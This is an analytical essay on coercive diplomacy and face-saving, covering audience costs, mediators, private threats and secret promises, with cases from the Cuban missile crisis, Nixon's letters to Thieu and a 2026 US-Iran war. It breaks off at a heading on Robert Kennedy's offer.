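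Authoritarian leaders can also misread democratic threats, as Snyder and Borghard reported. Khrushchev is the best-known example, and Trachtenberg also concluded that he gave little serious thought to American domestic politics during the Cuban crisis.

In October 2025, Takei and colleagues asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that a foreign country threatened to remove a United States base by force and then did nothing. Respondents expected the leader's domestic approval to be about 29 points lower than if he had made no threat. The expected drop was 27 points for a democratic leader and 30 for a dictator, a difference too small to be meaningful. The threat also raised the share of respondents who expected an attack, by about 22 points for a democracy and 24 for a dictatorship.

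This is good evidence that ordinary people can understand the idea when a researcher describes a clear threat. It also supports Weeks, because respondents did not think that dictators risked less by bluffing than democratic leaders did. But it only partly answers Snyder and Borghard, because officials in authoritarian governments often have to interpret ambiguous speeches, with advisers who may be afraid to contradict their leader.

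An autocrat may understand audience costs but look for them in the wrong place. A leader whose survival depends on a dozen colleagues might watch a democratic president's generals and advisers and treat his televised speech as a performance for the public. If Snyder and Borghard are right, a democracy that makes its threat in public may risk audience costs to send a signal that the target does not receive.

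Making a threat public may make it harder for the target's leader to comply. Suppose that he values the concession at 20, would lose another 10 by yielding to a private threat, and expects to lose 35 by refusing. He yields, since 30 is less than 35. If the coercer makes the threat in a public speech, the leader would lose 30 on top of the concession by yielding, or 50 in all. He still yields if he believes that the speech has committed the coercer and now expects to lose 60 by refusing. If he thinks the speech is only for show, he still expects to lose 35 by refusing, so he refuses.

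## Ways to make a public concession easier to accept

A leader who gives way in public can still influence how people judge him. He can explain the decision, act on a mediator's proposal, or get the other side to concede something at the same time. These face-saving devices reduce what he loses by being seen to yield, without changing the main concession. The leader in the earlier example values the concession at 20, would lose 30 by being seen to yield, and expects to lose 40 by refusing. He will yield in public if a device cuts the 30 to less than 20.

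Critics can attack a concession in several ways, and each device answers a different attack.

| Device | What critics would say | What the leader can reply | Who is most likely to accept the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason or new information | He broke his word | The facts changed | Voters, and colleagues who can check the facts |
| A milder measure in place of force | He did nothing | We are punishing them another way | Voters who want some response |
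| An appeal to national identity | He was weak | Restraint is part of who we are | The wider public, but fewer nationalists |
| A mediator or court | He obeyed the enemy | We accepted a neutral proposal | Voters and friendly governments |
| A matching concession | He gave something for nothing | They gave way too | Voters and colleagues |
| Wording that each side can read its own way | He signed their terms | Our reading is the right one | Supporters who hear only his reading |

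Devices that rely on a good story should work better on voters than on a leader's colleagues, who usually know what the coercer demanded.

### Quek and Johnston's experiment in China

Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested several of these devices in a 2015 survey experiment in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. They compared approval of a leader who simply made concessions, the baseline, with approval of a leader who made concessions in one of five other ways.

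Quek and Johnston compared public approval of a Chinese leader who backed down in five different ways. Approval rose above the baseline when he promised economic sanctions instead of force, said that China is a peaceful nation, pointed to the damage that a conflict would do to China's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. It fell below the baseline when he backed down in the face of American military threats, and the fall was especially large among nationalists and hawks.

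The fifth result is the most useful for separating the cost of yielding from audience costs. People disliked a concession more when they knew that a foreign threat had prompted it, which was also the point of Schelling's Guantánamo example. In the experiment, however, the threat came from a third party, the United States, which was backing Japan against China, so respondents may have objected partly to the interference.

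Quek and Johnston warn that if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, an American strategy of compelling China by making a crisis more damaging may make it harder for those leaders to back down. Whether public opinion constrains them is uncertain, because surveys do not reach the small group of people who can remove a Chinese leader.

Comparing a device with a plain concession also does not show how much of the lost approval the device can restore. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of people approve of a leader who stands firm, 30 percent approve of one who simply concedes, and 40 percent approve of one who concedes after United Nations mediation. Mediation raises the leader's approval by 10 points, but it is still 20 points lower than if he had stood firm. Respondents also heard only one explanation, whereas a real leader's rivals would offer their own.

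### Explanations and substitutes

A leader who abandons a threat looks better to voters if they think he responded to new information than if they think he was bluffing or incompetent. In 2012 the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that an American president who backed down suffered a smaller penalty if he said he had learned something new. A leader who yields to coercion without having publicly vowed to resist has no inconsistency to explain, so he needs a reason that makes the concession seem sensible, such as the economic cost of a conflict.

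A leader can also do something less drastic than he threatened. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2019 that audience costs were smaller when a leader replaced the threatened action with a different one than when he simply backed down. The promise of sanctions in Quek and Johnston's experiment is another example. A government might remove its missiles as demanded and announce trade restrictions against the coercer on the same day. The restrictions would also hurt the government's own firms, and the coercer might take them as a sign that the government has not really complied.

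These excuses work less well when the leader has broken a promise to an ally. Quek, Mark Souva and Weifang Xu tested how democratic leaders might avoid punishment for abandoning an alliance in a 2023 experiment, summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. The backlash was weaker when keeping the promise could have been costly, but several ways of avoiding blame that work when a leader abandons a threat did not work when a leader abandoned an ally. A target that complies by withdrawing protection from another country may therefore have fewer excuses than one that gives up something of its own.

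An appeal to national identity answers the charge of weakness by changing what counts as strength. It needs a self-image that people already accept, so "peaceful identity" is a natural choice for the Chinese government, which has long described the country as peaceful. In *Managing Nationalism*, Quek and Samuel Chan (2024) tested how far the Chinese government can restrain anti-foreign feeling. The government's methods of persuasion made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when their feelings about the rival did not change. The methods worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, unless those citizens knew the government was trying to persuade them. This exception suggests that some patriots follow their government's lead once they recognise it, though they may also have been giving the answer they thought was expected.

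The words used to describe a concession may matter as much as the reason for it. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) describes a survey of 2,506 mainland Chinese adults. The survey report concluded that the public was "ready to deal but not back down". A government could therefore give up what a foreign state demands and call it a deal. The backlash in Taiwan over an imagined surrender of Kinmen shows that some losses are too visible to present this way.

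China's behaviour also fits the idea that tough language can accompany a retreat. In *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, a study of three decades of crises in the South China Sea and elsewhere, Tønnesson (2023) argues that China tends to back down, amid heavy rhetoric, when it risks a major conflict. This pattern doesn't show that the rhetoric made retreat possible, because Chinese leaders might have retreated anyway and talked tough out of habit.

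### Mediators and courts

A third party can provide political cover, meaning a ruling, proposal or request that lets a leader present a concession as something other than surrender. A leader who withdraws troops because the enemy demanded it looks weak, but if the United Nations asked both sides to withdraw, he can say that he made the same withdrawal as a responsible member of the international community.

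A court or mediator can give a leader political cover in two ways. The leader can shift the blame by saying that he argued his case and the judges decided otherwise. A ruling can also inform the public, since a citizen who can't tell whether half of a disputed valley is a fair share may accept a neutral court's judgment. Blame-shifting works even if people think the ruling was wrong, but a ruling informs people only if they trust the court. A leader gains little either way if his public thinks the mediator favors the enemy.

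In a 2006 study of territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, Todd Allee and Paul Huth argued that leaders who expect to be punished at home for making concessions themselves should prefer a legal ruling to a negotiated settlement. They found that leaders were more likely to turn to arbitration or a court when they faced strong domestic opposition and when the territory mattered a great deal to the public. This is good evidence that leaders expect rulings to protect them, but weaker evidence that rulings actually protect them, because leaders may overestimate the protection.

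Legal cover is also available only in some disputes. A court can decide who owns an island under old treaties, but it has no obvious basis for deciding whether a state should stop an otherwise lawful military programme. Both sides also have to accept the court's authority, and a strong coercer may not want to risk losing. But a mediator can propose anything, and either side can reject the proposal without breaking the law.

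Face-saving cover will not fool a general who has seen the coercer's ultimatum, but he may still welcome it because it protects the armed forces from the charge that they were beaten.

### Help from the other side

The coercer can also reduce the target's loss from yielding. The simplest way is to make a concession of its own in public, as Kennedy did when he promised not to invade Cuba. Unlike the other devices, a matching concession can be worth something in itself. If the leader in the example receives something he values at 5, and being able to point to it cuts his loss from being seen to yield from 30 to 20, his total loss from yielding falls from 50 to 35, and he yields even though what he received was small.

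A coercer may also need a matching concession to back down, and that concession can be nearly empty. In January 2026 President Trump demanded American ownership of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and threatened tariffs on Europe. He then dropped the threat, saying that he and the head of NATO had agreed on the "framework of a future deal" on Arctic security. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV calls this a pretext, since American forces already had wide freedom to operate in Greenland.

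*Win-Win Deescalation* (Quek and John Koo 2024) reports an experiment, run during the trade war between the United States and China, on how two governments can both claim to have won. Some ways of framing a retreat led Chinese respondents to see it as a win and reduced their government's audience costs. But when the American government used the same frames, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort, even if the United States was the side backing down. A coercer that wants compliance should therefore be careful about celebrating it. This is hard for an elected leader, who wants credit from his own voters and can't easily boast to them without the target's public hearing it.

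A state's words can also make it easier for an opponent to drop a public commitment when the opponent would be punished for backing down. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, tested a counterthreat, a reassurance, and an appeal to norms of right conduct. Each can reduce both the opponent's public costs of backing down and the perceived damage to its reputation.

A counterthreat can make a concession easier to accept. This seems to conflict with the Chinese experiment, in which an American threat made backing down less popular. The difference may lie in who the public thinks started the confrontation. When a leader has threatened another country, a threat in return shows his public that the venture is more dangerous than it seemed, which is a reason to stop. But people who think a foreign power is bullying them take the same threat as an insult. If this is right, a coercer should not expect its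 threats to give the target's leader an excuse for backing down.

Making a concession easier to accept at home does not necessarily change what foreign governments conclude from it. *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (Kohama, Quek and Tago 2024) reports experiments in Japan about the country's dispute with China. Strategies that reduced a leader's costs at home also made the leader's own public think that the country's reputation had suffered less, but they generally did not reduce the damage as outsiders judged it.

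A mediator's proposal, like secrecy, does not prevent the losses that further demands would bring. This is a serious limit for a target that fears such demands. Such a target may also need an assurance against them or a smaller demand.

### The war between the United States and Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran, and the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The United States and Iran were each trying to coerce the other, the former by bombing and the latter by driving up oil prices. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the case is a poor guide to how a nuclear-armed target would act, but it contains nearly every device in the table.

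In early March Trump said that he would accept no deal except "unconditional surrender", a demand that leaves its target no way to save face. On the morning of 7 April he warned that "a whole civilisation will die tonight" unless Iran made a deal. He had given Iran until that evening to open the strait. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, urged him to extend the deadline by two weeks and asked Iran to open the strait for the same period. Trump announced a two-week ceasefire less than two hours before the deadline.

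Sharif's request gave both governments political cover. Trump could say he had granted a mediator's request, and Iran could open the strait at Pakistan's suggestion instead of under an American ultimatum. The steps were also roughly matched, since the United States would stop bombing while Iran let ships through. Trump also explained his decision by saying that American forces had already met and exceeded all their military objectives and that Iran had offered a workable plan.

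The White House denied that Trump had backed down over Iran. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called his language part of a "tough negotiating style" and said the world should take his word very seriously, according to *Trump's abrupt Iran reversal exposes limits of his leverage*, a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times. Jonathan Panikoff, a former American intelligence official, told Reuters that Trump had taken Iran to the edge and found the temporary way out he had been hoping for. Critics revived the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out". Jon Alterman, of a Washington think tank, said Trump was trapped by his own hyperbole, because he could not have destroyed Iranian civilisation and would have faced severe consequences for trying.

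On 17 June American officials released a 14-point memorandum of understanding, which Trump and Iran's president signed that evening. The memorandum differed a great deal from what Washington had said earlier, as noted in a New York Times analysis in The Indian Express.

| Earlier American position | June memorandum |
|---|---|
| No deal except unconditional surrender | Iran resumes oil sales and leaves the details of its nuclear programme to later talks |
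| Secretary of State Marco Rubio would accept only the free passage that existed before the war | Wording that might let Iran negotiate lasting authority over the strait |
| Trump condemned President Obama for releasing frozen Iranian money | A path to releasing billions of dollars, which Trump said would depend on Iran's good behaviour |

Trump presented the deal as something no president had managed in 47 years. Iran's government could also claim success because it had survived the war, would earn billions of dollars from oil, and had conceded little on its nuclear programme. Former Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the agreement's only achievement was the likely reopening of a strait that had been open before the war. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, called the war the worst foreign policy blunder in decades. Tahir (2026), in *A negotiated defeat*, thought the text was closer to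 the 2015 nuclear agreement than to the promised victory, but with much vaguer mechanisms for verification and enforcement.

### How the wording came apart

The passage on the strait let each government tell its public that it had protected its position. But it did not settle who controlled the waterway, and the two sides were soon fighting over it. By 29 June they had agreed to stop a new round of military exchanges, but IANS reported in *Hormuz truce holds as US, Iran resume talks* (2026) that they still disagreed about who had authority there. By 12 July Trump had declared the ceasefire over. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later complained that fighting had resumed only 15 days after the agreement.

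Vague wording had helped to get the memorandum signed by postponing the hardest question. Delay can be worthwhile if the two sides use the time to settle the question or if it becomes less important. But ships needed to pass through the strait every day, so someone had to decide immediately which route they would take and whose permission they needed. Vague wording will probably last longer when nobody has to act on the matter soon.

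Both sides then made the remaining concessions harder. In July Washington was demanding that Iran publicly promise not to attack ships, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026). A quiet halt to the attacks would have reopened the strait just as well for as long as it lasted. A public promise would have given shipping companies more confidence, but it would also have made Iran's retreat obvious. Iran's new supreme leader had publicly vowed revenge for his predecessor's killing, so yielding would have meant breaking his vow.

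By September, negotiators were discussing a phased exchange in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade of Iranian ports, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). They also disagreed over the order of the steps, because the side that moves first can look as though it gave in. Through Qatari mediators, Iran proposed a seven-day timetable in which the United States would act first. Mediators suggested shortening it to two days, and the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт reported Araghchi as saying it could take one day or even two hours. A shorter gap makes the steps look more like a simultaneous exchange and gives each side less time to cheat, but the United States would still have had to go first.

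Araghchi also said that many of Iran's demands already bore Trump's signature. In principle, Trump could therefore comply and say that he was carrying out his own agreement instead of accepting Iran's terms. By November, however, Trump had called the memorandum a waste of time, according to World Israel News, and Araghchi had told journalists that it was no longer on the table, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

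On 4 December the strait was still dangerous and disputed. Iran said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions in full, while the White House insisted that its shipping lanes were safe and open. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that the American blockade had turned back 163 ships and that oil prices were more than 30 percent above their prewar level.

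### Whether the devices or the economy ended the fighting

Economic pressure could explain both of Trump's retreats without face-saving devices. Petrol prices had risen sharply before the April ceasefire. In June he told reporters that he had not wanted comparisons with Herbert Hoover, the president at the start of the Great Depression, and that the world would have begun to run out of oil stockpiles if the war had gone on. Keeping the strait open by force would also have been a huge task. A retired Marine officer told the Associated Press it would take 30,000 to 45,000 troops and might last 20 years.

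The economy explains why Trump wanted to stop, but not why he stopped the way he did. He could have let the deadline pass in silence. Instead, he agreed to a request from Pakistan, the mediator, and claimed that he had met his objectives, which suggests that he or his advisers cared how the retreat looked. The public record does not show whether he would have fought on without Pakistan's request. The request and the claim of success may have affected only the timing and wording of a ceasefire he already wanted.

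The case is an even weaker test of audience costs. Trump made a specific threat with a deadline and did not carry it out, which is the situation Fearon described. But Reuters noted that his approval ratings were falling before he reversed himself, so a low rating afterwards would not show that voters had punished the broken threat. Fuel prices, American deaths and dislike of the threat itself would all have contributed. Pope Leo XIV and Democratic lawmakers had condemned the threat while it was still in force, and people appalled by it had little reason to punish Trump for dropping it.

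Investors rewarded Trump immediately for the April ceasefire, sending the S&P 500 up 2.5 percent. They had also cheered when he reduced his tariffs in 2025. For a leader who watches the stock market closely, as Trump does, the gain from backing down may exceed the penalty. His party's hawks disliked the June agreement, and many would not repeat the administration's arguments for it, but the Times noted that some of the most outspoken critics were already leaving office. Cassidy had lost his primary after Trump campaigned against him. Trump also cannot run for president again, so voters have no direct way to remove him.

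Reuters' sources described the penalty abroad most clearly. A Republican lawmaker in touch with the White House on 7 April said that Trump's threats were losing their surprise value, and analysts worried that China and Russia were learning to ignore them. This fits the Japanese finding that a leader's explanations do little to repair his reputation among outsiders. Carrying out threats can repair it, and Trump had done so in Venezuela in January and in Iran in February. Foreign governments therefore had evidence both that he would back down and that he would follow through.

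By December each side was publicly calling the other the loser. Trump said that the United States was "kicking the hell out of Iran" and no longer needed a deal. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, accused him of lacking "the courage to admit defeat". If Quek and Koo's results apply outside China, such statements make it harder for the other government to claim success to its own people. Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying messages between the two governments, which let them communicate without having to posture for their publics.

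## Private threats and secret promises

A coercer can also threaten in private, so that the target's public never learns about it. Governments have done this for as long as they have had diplomats. Fearon's theory, however, implies that private threats should seldom work, because voters can't punish their leader for abandoning a threat they never heard about.

### Kurizaki's model

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) explains why private threats can work, using a model in which both leaders have a domestic audience. In outline, the coercer can do nothing, threaten in public or threaten in private. If threatened, the target yields or resists, and if it resists, the coercer fights or backs down. When the threat is public, the coercer's leader suffers at home for backing down, as does the target's leader for yielding, but neither does when the threat is private. Publicity therefore makes a threat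 more believable but also makes yielding more damaging.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the target's leader would lose 100 in a war and 30 by being seen to yield. He knows only that war would bring the coercer anything from a gain of 30 to a loss of 70, all equally likely. After a private threat the coercer can back down without loss, so it will fight only if it would gain from war, which has a 30 percent chance. The leader therefore expects to lose 30 by resisting, and he yields if he values the concession at less than 30.

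If the coercer threatens in public and its leader would lose 20 at home by backing down, he will fight unless he would lose more than 20 in a war. The chance of war if the target resists rises to 50 percent, and the target now expects to lose 50 by resisting. But its leader would lose 30 by yielding, on top of the concession, so he yields only if he values the concession at less than 20. The public threat is more believable than the private one but less likely to make the target yield.

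| Threat | Chance that the coercer would fight | Target yields if it values the concession at less than |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 30% | 30 |
| Public, coercer's leader would lose 20 by backing down | 50% | 20 |
| Public, coercer's leader would lose 70 by backing down | 100% | 70 |

If the target values the concession at 25, the private threat works as well as the strongest public one, even though the target thinks the private threat is probably a bluff. Kurizaki's main result has this form: a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public threat. In the simplified version here, publicity helps the coercer only when

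(chance of war after a public threat − chance after a private one) × target's loss from war > cost of yielding

With these figures, publicity has to raise the chance of war by more than 30 percentage points. A public threat is therefore better when the coercer's leader would be punished severely for backing down, or when the target's leader would lose little by yielding publicly. A private threat is better when the target's leader has much to fear at home. If Snyder and Borghard are right that publics punish empty threats only lightly, publicity will seldom raise the chance of war by that much.

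Private threats also do less harm when the coercer has misjudged the target. Suppose the target values the concession at 80 and resists every threat in the table. The strongest public threat then makes war certain, even if war would cost the coercer 60, whereas a private threat leads to war only if the coercer would gain from it.

The argument's main weakness is its assumption that a leader suffers nothing at home for yielding to a private threat, since his colleagues will often know about it. If 20 of the 30 would come from them, he yields to the private threat only when he values the concession at less than 10, and even the weaker public threat works better.

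Kurizaki illustrates the model with the Alaska boundary dispute between the United States and Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign affairs. The two countries disagreed about who owned the inlets that gave access to the Klondike goldfields, and in 1903 they referred the question to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and the English Lord Chief Justice, Lord Alverstone. President Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that if the tribunal failed to agree, he would have the boundary drawn without them. Alverstone sided with the Americans, and the British government could present the result as a judge's decision because its public had heard no ultimatum. The threat's effect is uncertain, since Britain also wanted American friendship and Alverstone may have thought the American case was stronger.

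### Whether governments believe private threats

Kurizaki's argument depends on private threats having some credibility, and theorists have offered reasons why they might. Anne Sartori argues that a government caught bluffing will find it harder to persuade others next time. A private threat can also damage relations or lead the target to arm, which gives a government reason not to bluff. But the same risks can deter a government that would carry out its threat from making it. In the model in Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2024), states that are willing to fight sometimes act as if they aren't, to catch the other side unprepared.

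The most detailed evidence comes from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union was trying to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. For *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) collected 3,977 State Department documents (mostly cables recording private Soviet statements), 10,715 translations of public statements, and 3,726 White House documents. They coded a sample by hand for willingness to use force over Berlin and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also counted 91 hostile acts reported in the New York Times, mostly the halting of military convoys.

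They then measured how each signal affected the number of White House documents that expressed concern about Soviet resolve. In the long run, one more hostile act raised that number by about 15 percent of its weekly average. One more private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by about 8 percent, and one more public threat by about 2 percent, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. When they controlled for elections, other disputes and the change of president, the figures were about 12, 5 and 3 percent.

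Katagiri and Min attribute the difference to noise. A public statement has to serve several audiences at once, so officials find it hard to tell which words are meant for them. The public statements did vary more in how threatening they were than the private ones. Kennedy saw private letters in a similar way. In October 1961 he wrote to Khrushchev that their correspondence could be free of Cold War polemics if neither of them hinted at it in public. Katagiri and Min also describe the worldwide alert of American forces that the Nixon administration ordered to show resolve in October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Many Soviet leaders were puzzled and concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

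The study measures what American officials believed, not whether they gave way. It is also a weak test of audience costs, because the threats came from a government that voters could not remove and whose leader had already let one public ultimatum lapse in 1959. An elected leader's public threats might be more credible.

Survey experiments suggest that public threats are at most slightly more credible than private ones. A conjoint experiment randomly varies the features of a described crisis to see which of them change people's judgements. In the preprint *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), both kinds of threat made American respondents think a country was more likely to stand firm, and public threats did so slightly more. The results suggested that domestic audience costs were the reason. Another conjoint experiment found that precise threats were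 more credible than vague ones, but found little evidence that publicity mattered.

These results are compatible with those from Berlin, because a survey respondent reads each threat in one clear sentence, while a White House official has to pick it out of thousands of documents. Neither set of results suggests that publicity makes a threat much more believable, so a coercer facing a leader who would suffer badly for yielding in public has good reason to try a private threat first.

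### Rivals who keep the same secret

A private threat stays private only if both governments keep quiet, and the Korean War shows that enemies can do this even while fighting. Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft from bases in Manchuria, which American bombers had orders not to attack. Washington knew about the Soviet pilots, and in American Heritage a former member of a small Air Force unit in Seoul recalled listening to the Soviet air force's radio traffic. According to a review in Lawfare, the American government kept the secret until it declassified intelligence documents half a century later.

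The political scientist Austin Carson explains this silence in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) using the ideas of Erving Goffman, a sociologist who studied how people help one another avoid embarrassment. If Washington had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, it would have faced pressure to strike back, and Moscow would then have faced pressure to respond. By keeping quiet, the two governments created what Carson calls a "backstage", where each could exceed the limits of the war without forcing the other to escalate. He calls this "tacit collusion" because each kept the other's secret for its own reasons, without being asked.

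A review in Small Wars Journal (2020) notes that Carson does not claim his theory covers every covert intervention. The secret he describes also differs from a hidden concession, because neither side had given in and both feared the same wider war. When a target yields in secret, the coercer's leader may gain votes by revealing it, so he has less reason to keep quiet unless he also has something to hide.

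### Why anyone would trust a secret promise

A coercer's silence is easier to rely on than its promise to do something later. The coercer's public can't punish its leader for breaking a promise it never heard about. Three things can take the place of that punishment.

One thing that can hold a coercer to a secret promise is the target's power to reveal it. Suppose the coercer's leader would lose 10 by keeping his word and 25 if he cheated and was exposed, and he thinks the target is 60 percent likely to expose him if he cheats. His expected loss from cheating is 15, so he keeps his word. If he then wins his last election and would lose only 10 from exposure, his expected loss from cheating falls to 6, so he cheats. The target must also be willing to speak. A leader who received hidden compensation may gain by revealing it, because his public would learn that he got something in return, but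 a leader who hid his own surrender would reveal that surrender by speaking.

In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that secret reassurance can be persuasive because it makes the leader who offers it vulnerable. If he secretly offers an adversary something that his own public or allies would condemn, the adversary can hurt him by revealing it, and he would have little reason to take that risk if he didn't mean the offer. The risk is therefore good evidence that he is sincere when he makes the offer, but weaker evidence that he will be able to deliver.

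Two governments can also exchange their concessions in steps. If one side could gain 10 by taking everything and delivering nothing, dividing the exchange into five equal steps reduces its gain from cheating at any one step to 2, and cheating would also lose it the remaining steps. The method fails at the last step, when no later steps remain, and it doesn't work for a concession that a government has to make all at once.

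The target may be able to check for itself whether the coercer has kept a secret promise. If the promise is to remove weapons, as with the US Jupiter missiles in Turkey in 1962, a foreign government can see whether they have gone. A promise to fight for another state later can't be checked this way, and the visible steps that would make it more believable, such as stationing troops, would also reveal it, as the commentary *Veiled Vows and Bargaining Blunders* points out about secret alliances. A promise not to make further demands falls somewhere in between. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022) uses a formal model to show that states can reassure each other by keeping up a cooperative outward narrative, even without costly signals. A target that has received such a promise can at least watch how the coercer talks about the target in public.

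### Nixon's letters to Thieu

In October 1972 the American negotiator Henry Kissinger reached a draft peace agreement with North Vietnam that left North Vietnamese troops in the South. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected it. Nixon then used a private threat and a private promise to get Thieu to sign. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vietnam* file contains Nixon's letters from that autumn.

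On 8 November, the day after his re-election, Nixon suggested that Thieu save face by claiming the agreement as a military victory. On 14 November he gave Thieu his "absolute assurance" that he intended to take "swift and severe retaliatory action" if Hanoi broke the agreement. On 17 December he wrote that he would go ahead without Thieu if necessary, and that he meant the coming bombing of North Vietnam partly to show what he would do about violations. In *Letter from Richard Nixon to Nguyen Van Thieu*, dated 5 January, Nixon (1973) warned of the "gravest consequence" if Saigon rejected the settlement and promised to "respond with full force" if North Vietnam violated it. South Vietnam signed on 27 January.

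The bombing was the only thing that supported Nixon's promise, and the only part of it that Thieu could observe in advance. It showed that Nixon would bomb North Vietnam to get a settlement, but it was weak evidence that he would do so again once American troops and prisoners were home. Thieu had to sign first, and Nixon would have to deliver only if the North attacked.

In the summer of 1973 Congress prohibited further American combat in Indochina. Nixon resigned in August 1974, and the next day his successor, Gerald Ford, wrote to Thieu to renew assurances of support, according to correspondence at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. By January 1975 North Vietnamese forces had captured an entire province, and Ford asked Congress for another $300 million in military aid. In that message, held in the library's *Indochina* file, he wrote that Washington had told the South Vietnamese in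 1973 that it would not defend them with American forces but would give them the means to defend themselves, though Nixon's letters had promised more. Congress did not approve the money, no American bombers returned, and Saigon fell on 30 April.

Revealing the promise did not help. In April Senator Henry Jackson said he had reliable information about secret agreements with Saigon, and that nobody knew when Ford had learned of them all. The White House prepared a reply for its press secretary, saying that the private exchanges were the same in substance as Nixon's public statements and that the 1973 law had ruled out a military response anyway. On the day Saigon fell, a former South Vietnamese minister released two of the letters in Washington. Nixon had left office by then, and Ford had little to be embarrassed about because he had not written them.

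If the White House was right that Nixon had said much the same in public, a public promise failed along with the private one, and the case is weaker evidence against secrecy. Thieu may also have signed mainly because he feared losing American aid, whatever he thought of the promise. But secrecy did deprive him of information. If Nixon had asked Congress in January 1973 to endorse a promise to resume bombing, the answer would have shown Thieu how far he could rely on it before he signed. Nixon had hinted at the problem on 14 November 1972, when he wrote to Thieu that he would need public support to respond effectively.

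### Other ways that secrecy fails

A coercer can choose promises that successors and legislatures are less able to break. A president can withdraw weapons on his own authority within months, while he is still in office. But a promise to fight, send money, or lift sanctions that the legislature wrote into law depends on people who never agreed to it and may not know about it.

Allies left out of a secret deal can cause trouble when they learn of it, or merely suspect it. Canadians had no say in the exchanges between London and Washington in 1903, and the two Canadian members of the tribunal refused to sign its award. Secrecy also makes it easier to give different parties conflicting assurances. When Nixon promised Thieu retaliation, Kissinger had already told Chinese leaders that Washington could live with a communist victory in South Vietnam if enough time passed first. Thieu did not know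 this, so he could not take it into account when judging Nixon's promise.

Leaks are harder to prevent when many people know about the talks. Troitskiy discussed the diplomacy between the United States, Russia and Ukraine at an event at Tufts University. Partly secret talks can be especially bad for a mediator, who can't name the obstacles and is blamed when nothing happens. Heavy secrecy also encourages the parties to leak true or false details to gain an advantage. After the Alaska meeting of August 2025, American leaders spoke publicly of progress and predicted a summit between Russia and Ukraine, which the Kremlin soon rejected. Min adds that talks between heads of government are less likely to stay private than talks between lower officials.

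The chance of a leak affects whether a leader yields at all. The leader in the earlier example values the concession at 20 and expects to lose 40 by refusing. If exposure would cost him 30, the same as yielding openly, he yields in secret as long as the chance of a leak is below two thirds. But critics would also accuse him of lying about the concession. If that raises the cost of exposure to 50, he yields only if the chance of a leak is below 40 percent. With ten officials who each have a 5 percent chance of talking, it is already about 40 percent.

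## The secret trade of Jupiter missiles in 1962

Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis by publicly agreeing that the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba and that the United States would lift the quarantine and promise not to invade the island. They also secretly agreed that the United States would remove its Jupiters, nuclear missiles that could reach the Soviet Union, from Turkey. Historians can now check much of what the participants later claimed about the trade against both leaders' letters, the Soviet ambassador's reports and brief notes of the meeting at which the Soviet leadership agreed to withdraw the missiles.

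### Khrushchev's two offers

Khrushchev made his first offer in a private letter to Kennedy on 26 October (Khrushchev, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*). He suggested that Moscow declare its ships were carrying no weapons to Cuba, and that Washington declare it would neither invade Cuba nor support anyone who did. Cuba would then, he wrote, no longer need Soviet military specialists. He did not promise outright to remove the missiles, and he did not mention Turkey.

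The next day he asked for more, this time in public. Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, offered to remove the weapons that Kennedy considered offensive if the United States removed "its analogous means from Turkey". Each government would announce its pledge at the United Nations, inspectors trusted by the Security Council would check that both pledges were kept, and the exchange would take no more than a month. Moscow would also promise not to invade Turkey, and Washington would promise not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev could then have shown everyone that both sides had made the same concession.

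Kennedy thought this offer would be hard to refuse. He told his advisers that any rational person would see it as "a very fair trade", according to *Unsung Mediator*, a study of how acting UN Secretary-General U Thant helped to settle the crisis. He did not want to have to bomb and invade Cuba over a refusal to take missiles out of Turkey. Many of his advisers objected to linking the missiles in Cuba with those in Turkey, and the Turkish government rejected the proposal the same day. Meanwhile, a missile fired from Cuba brought down an American reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended launching a massive air strike on 28 or 29 October.

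Kennedy's public reply that evening dealt with the first letter and passed over most of the second. In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, Kennedy (1962) wrote that he read Khrushchev's proposals as an offer to remove the weapons under United Nations supervision, in return for an end to the quarantine and assurances against invasion. These terms were more definite than anything Khrushchev had written on 26 October, but Khrushchev could accept them as terms Kennedy had credited to him. Kennedy did not name Turkey. He said only that he would consider, with his allies, useful proposals for easing tension between the two alliances, and that work on the missile sites had to stop first.

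### What Robert Kennedy offered

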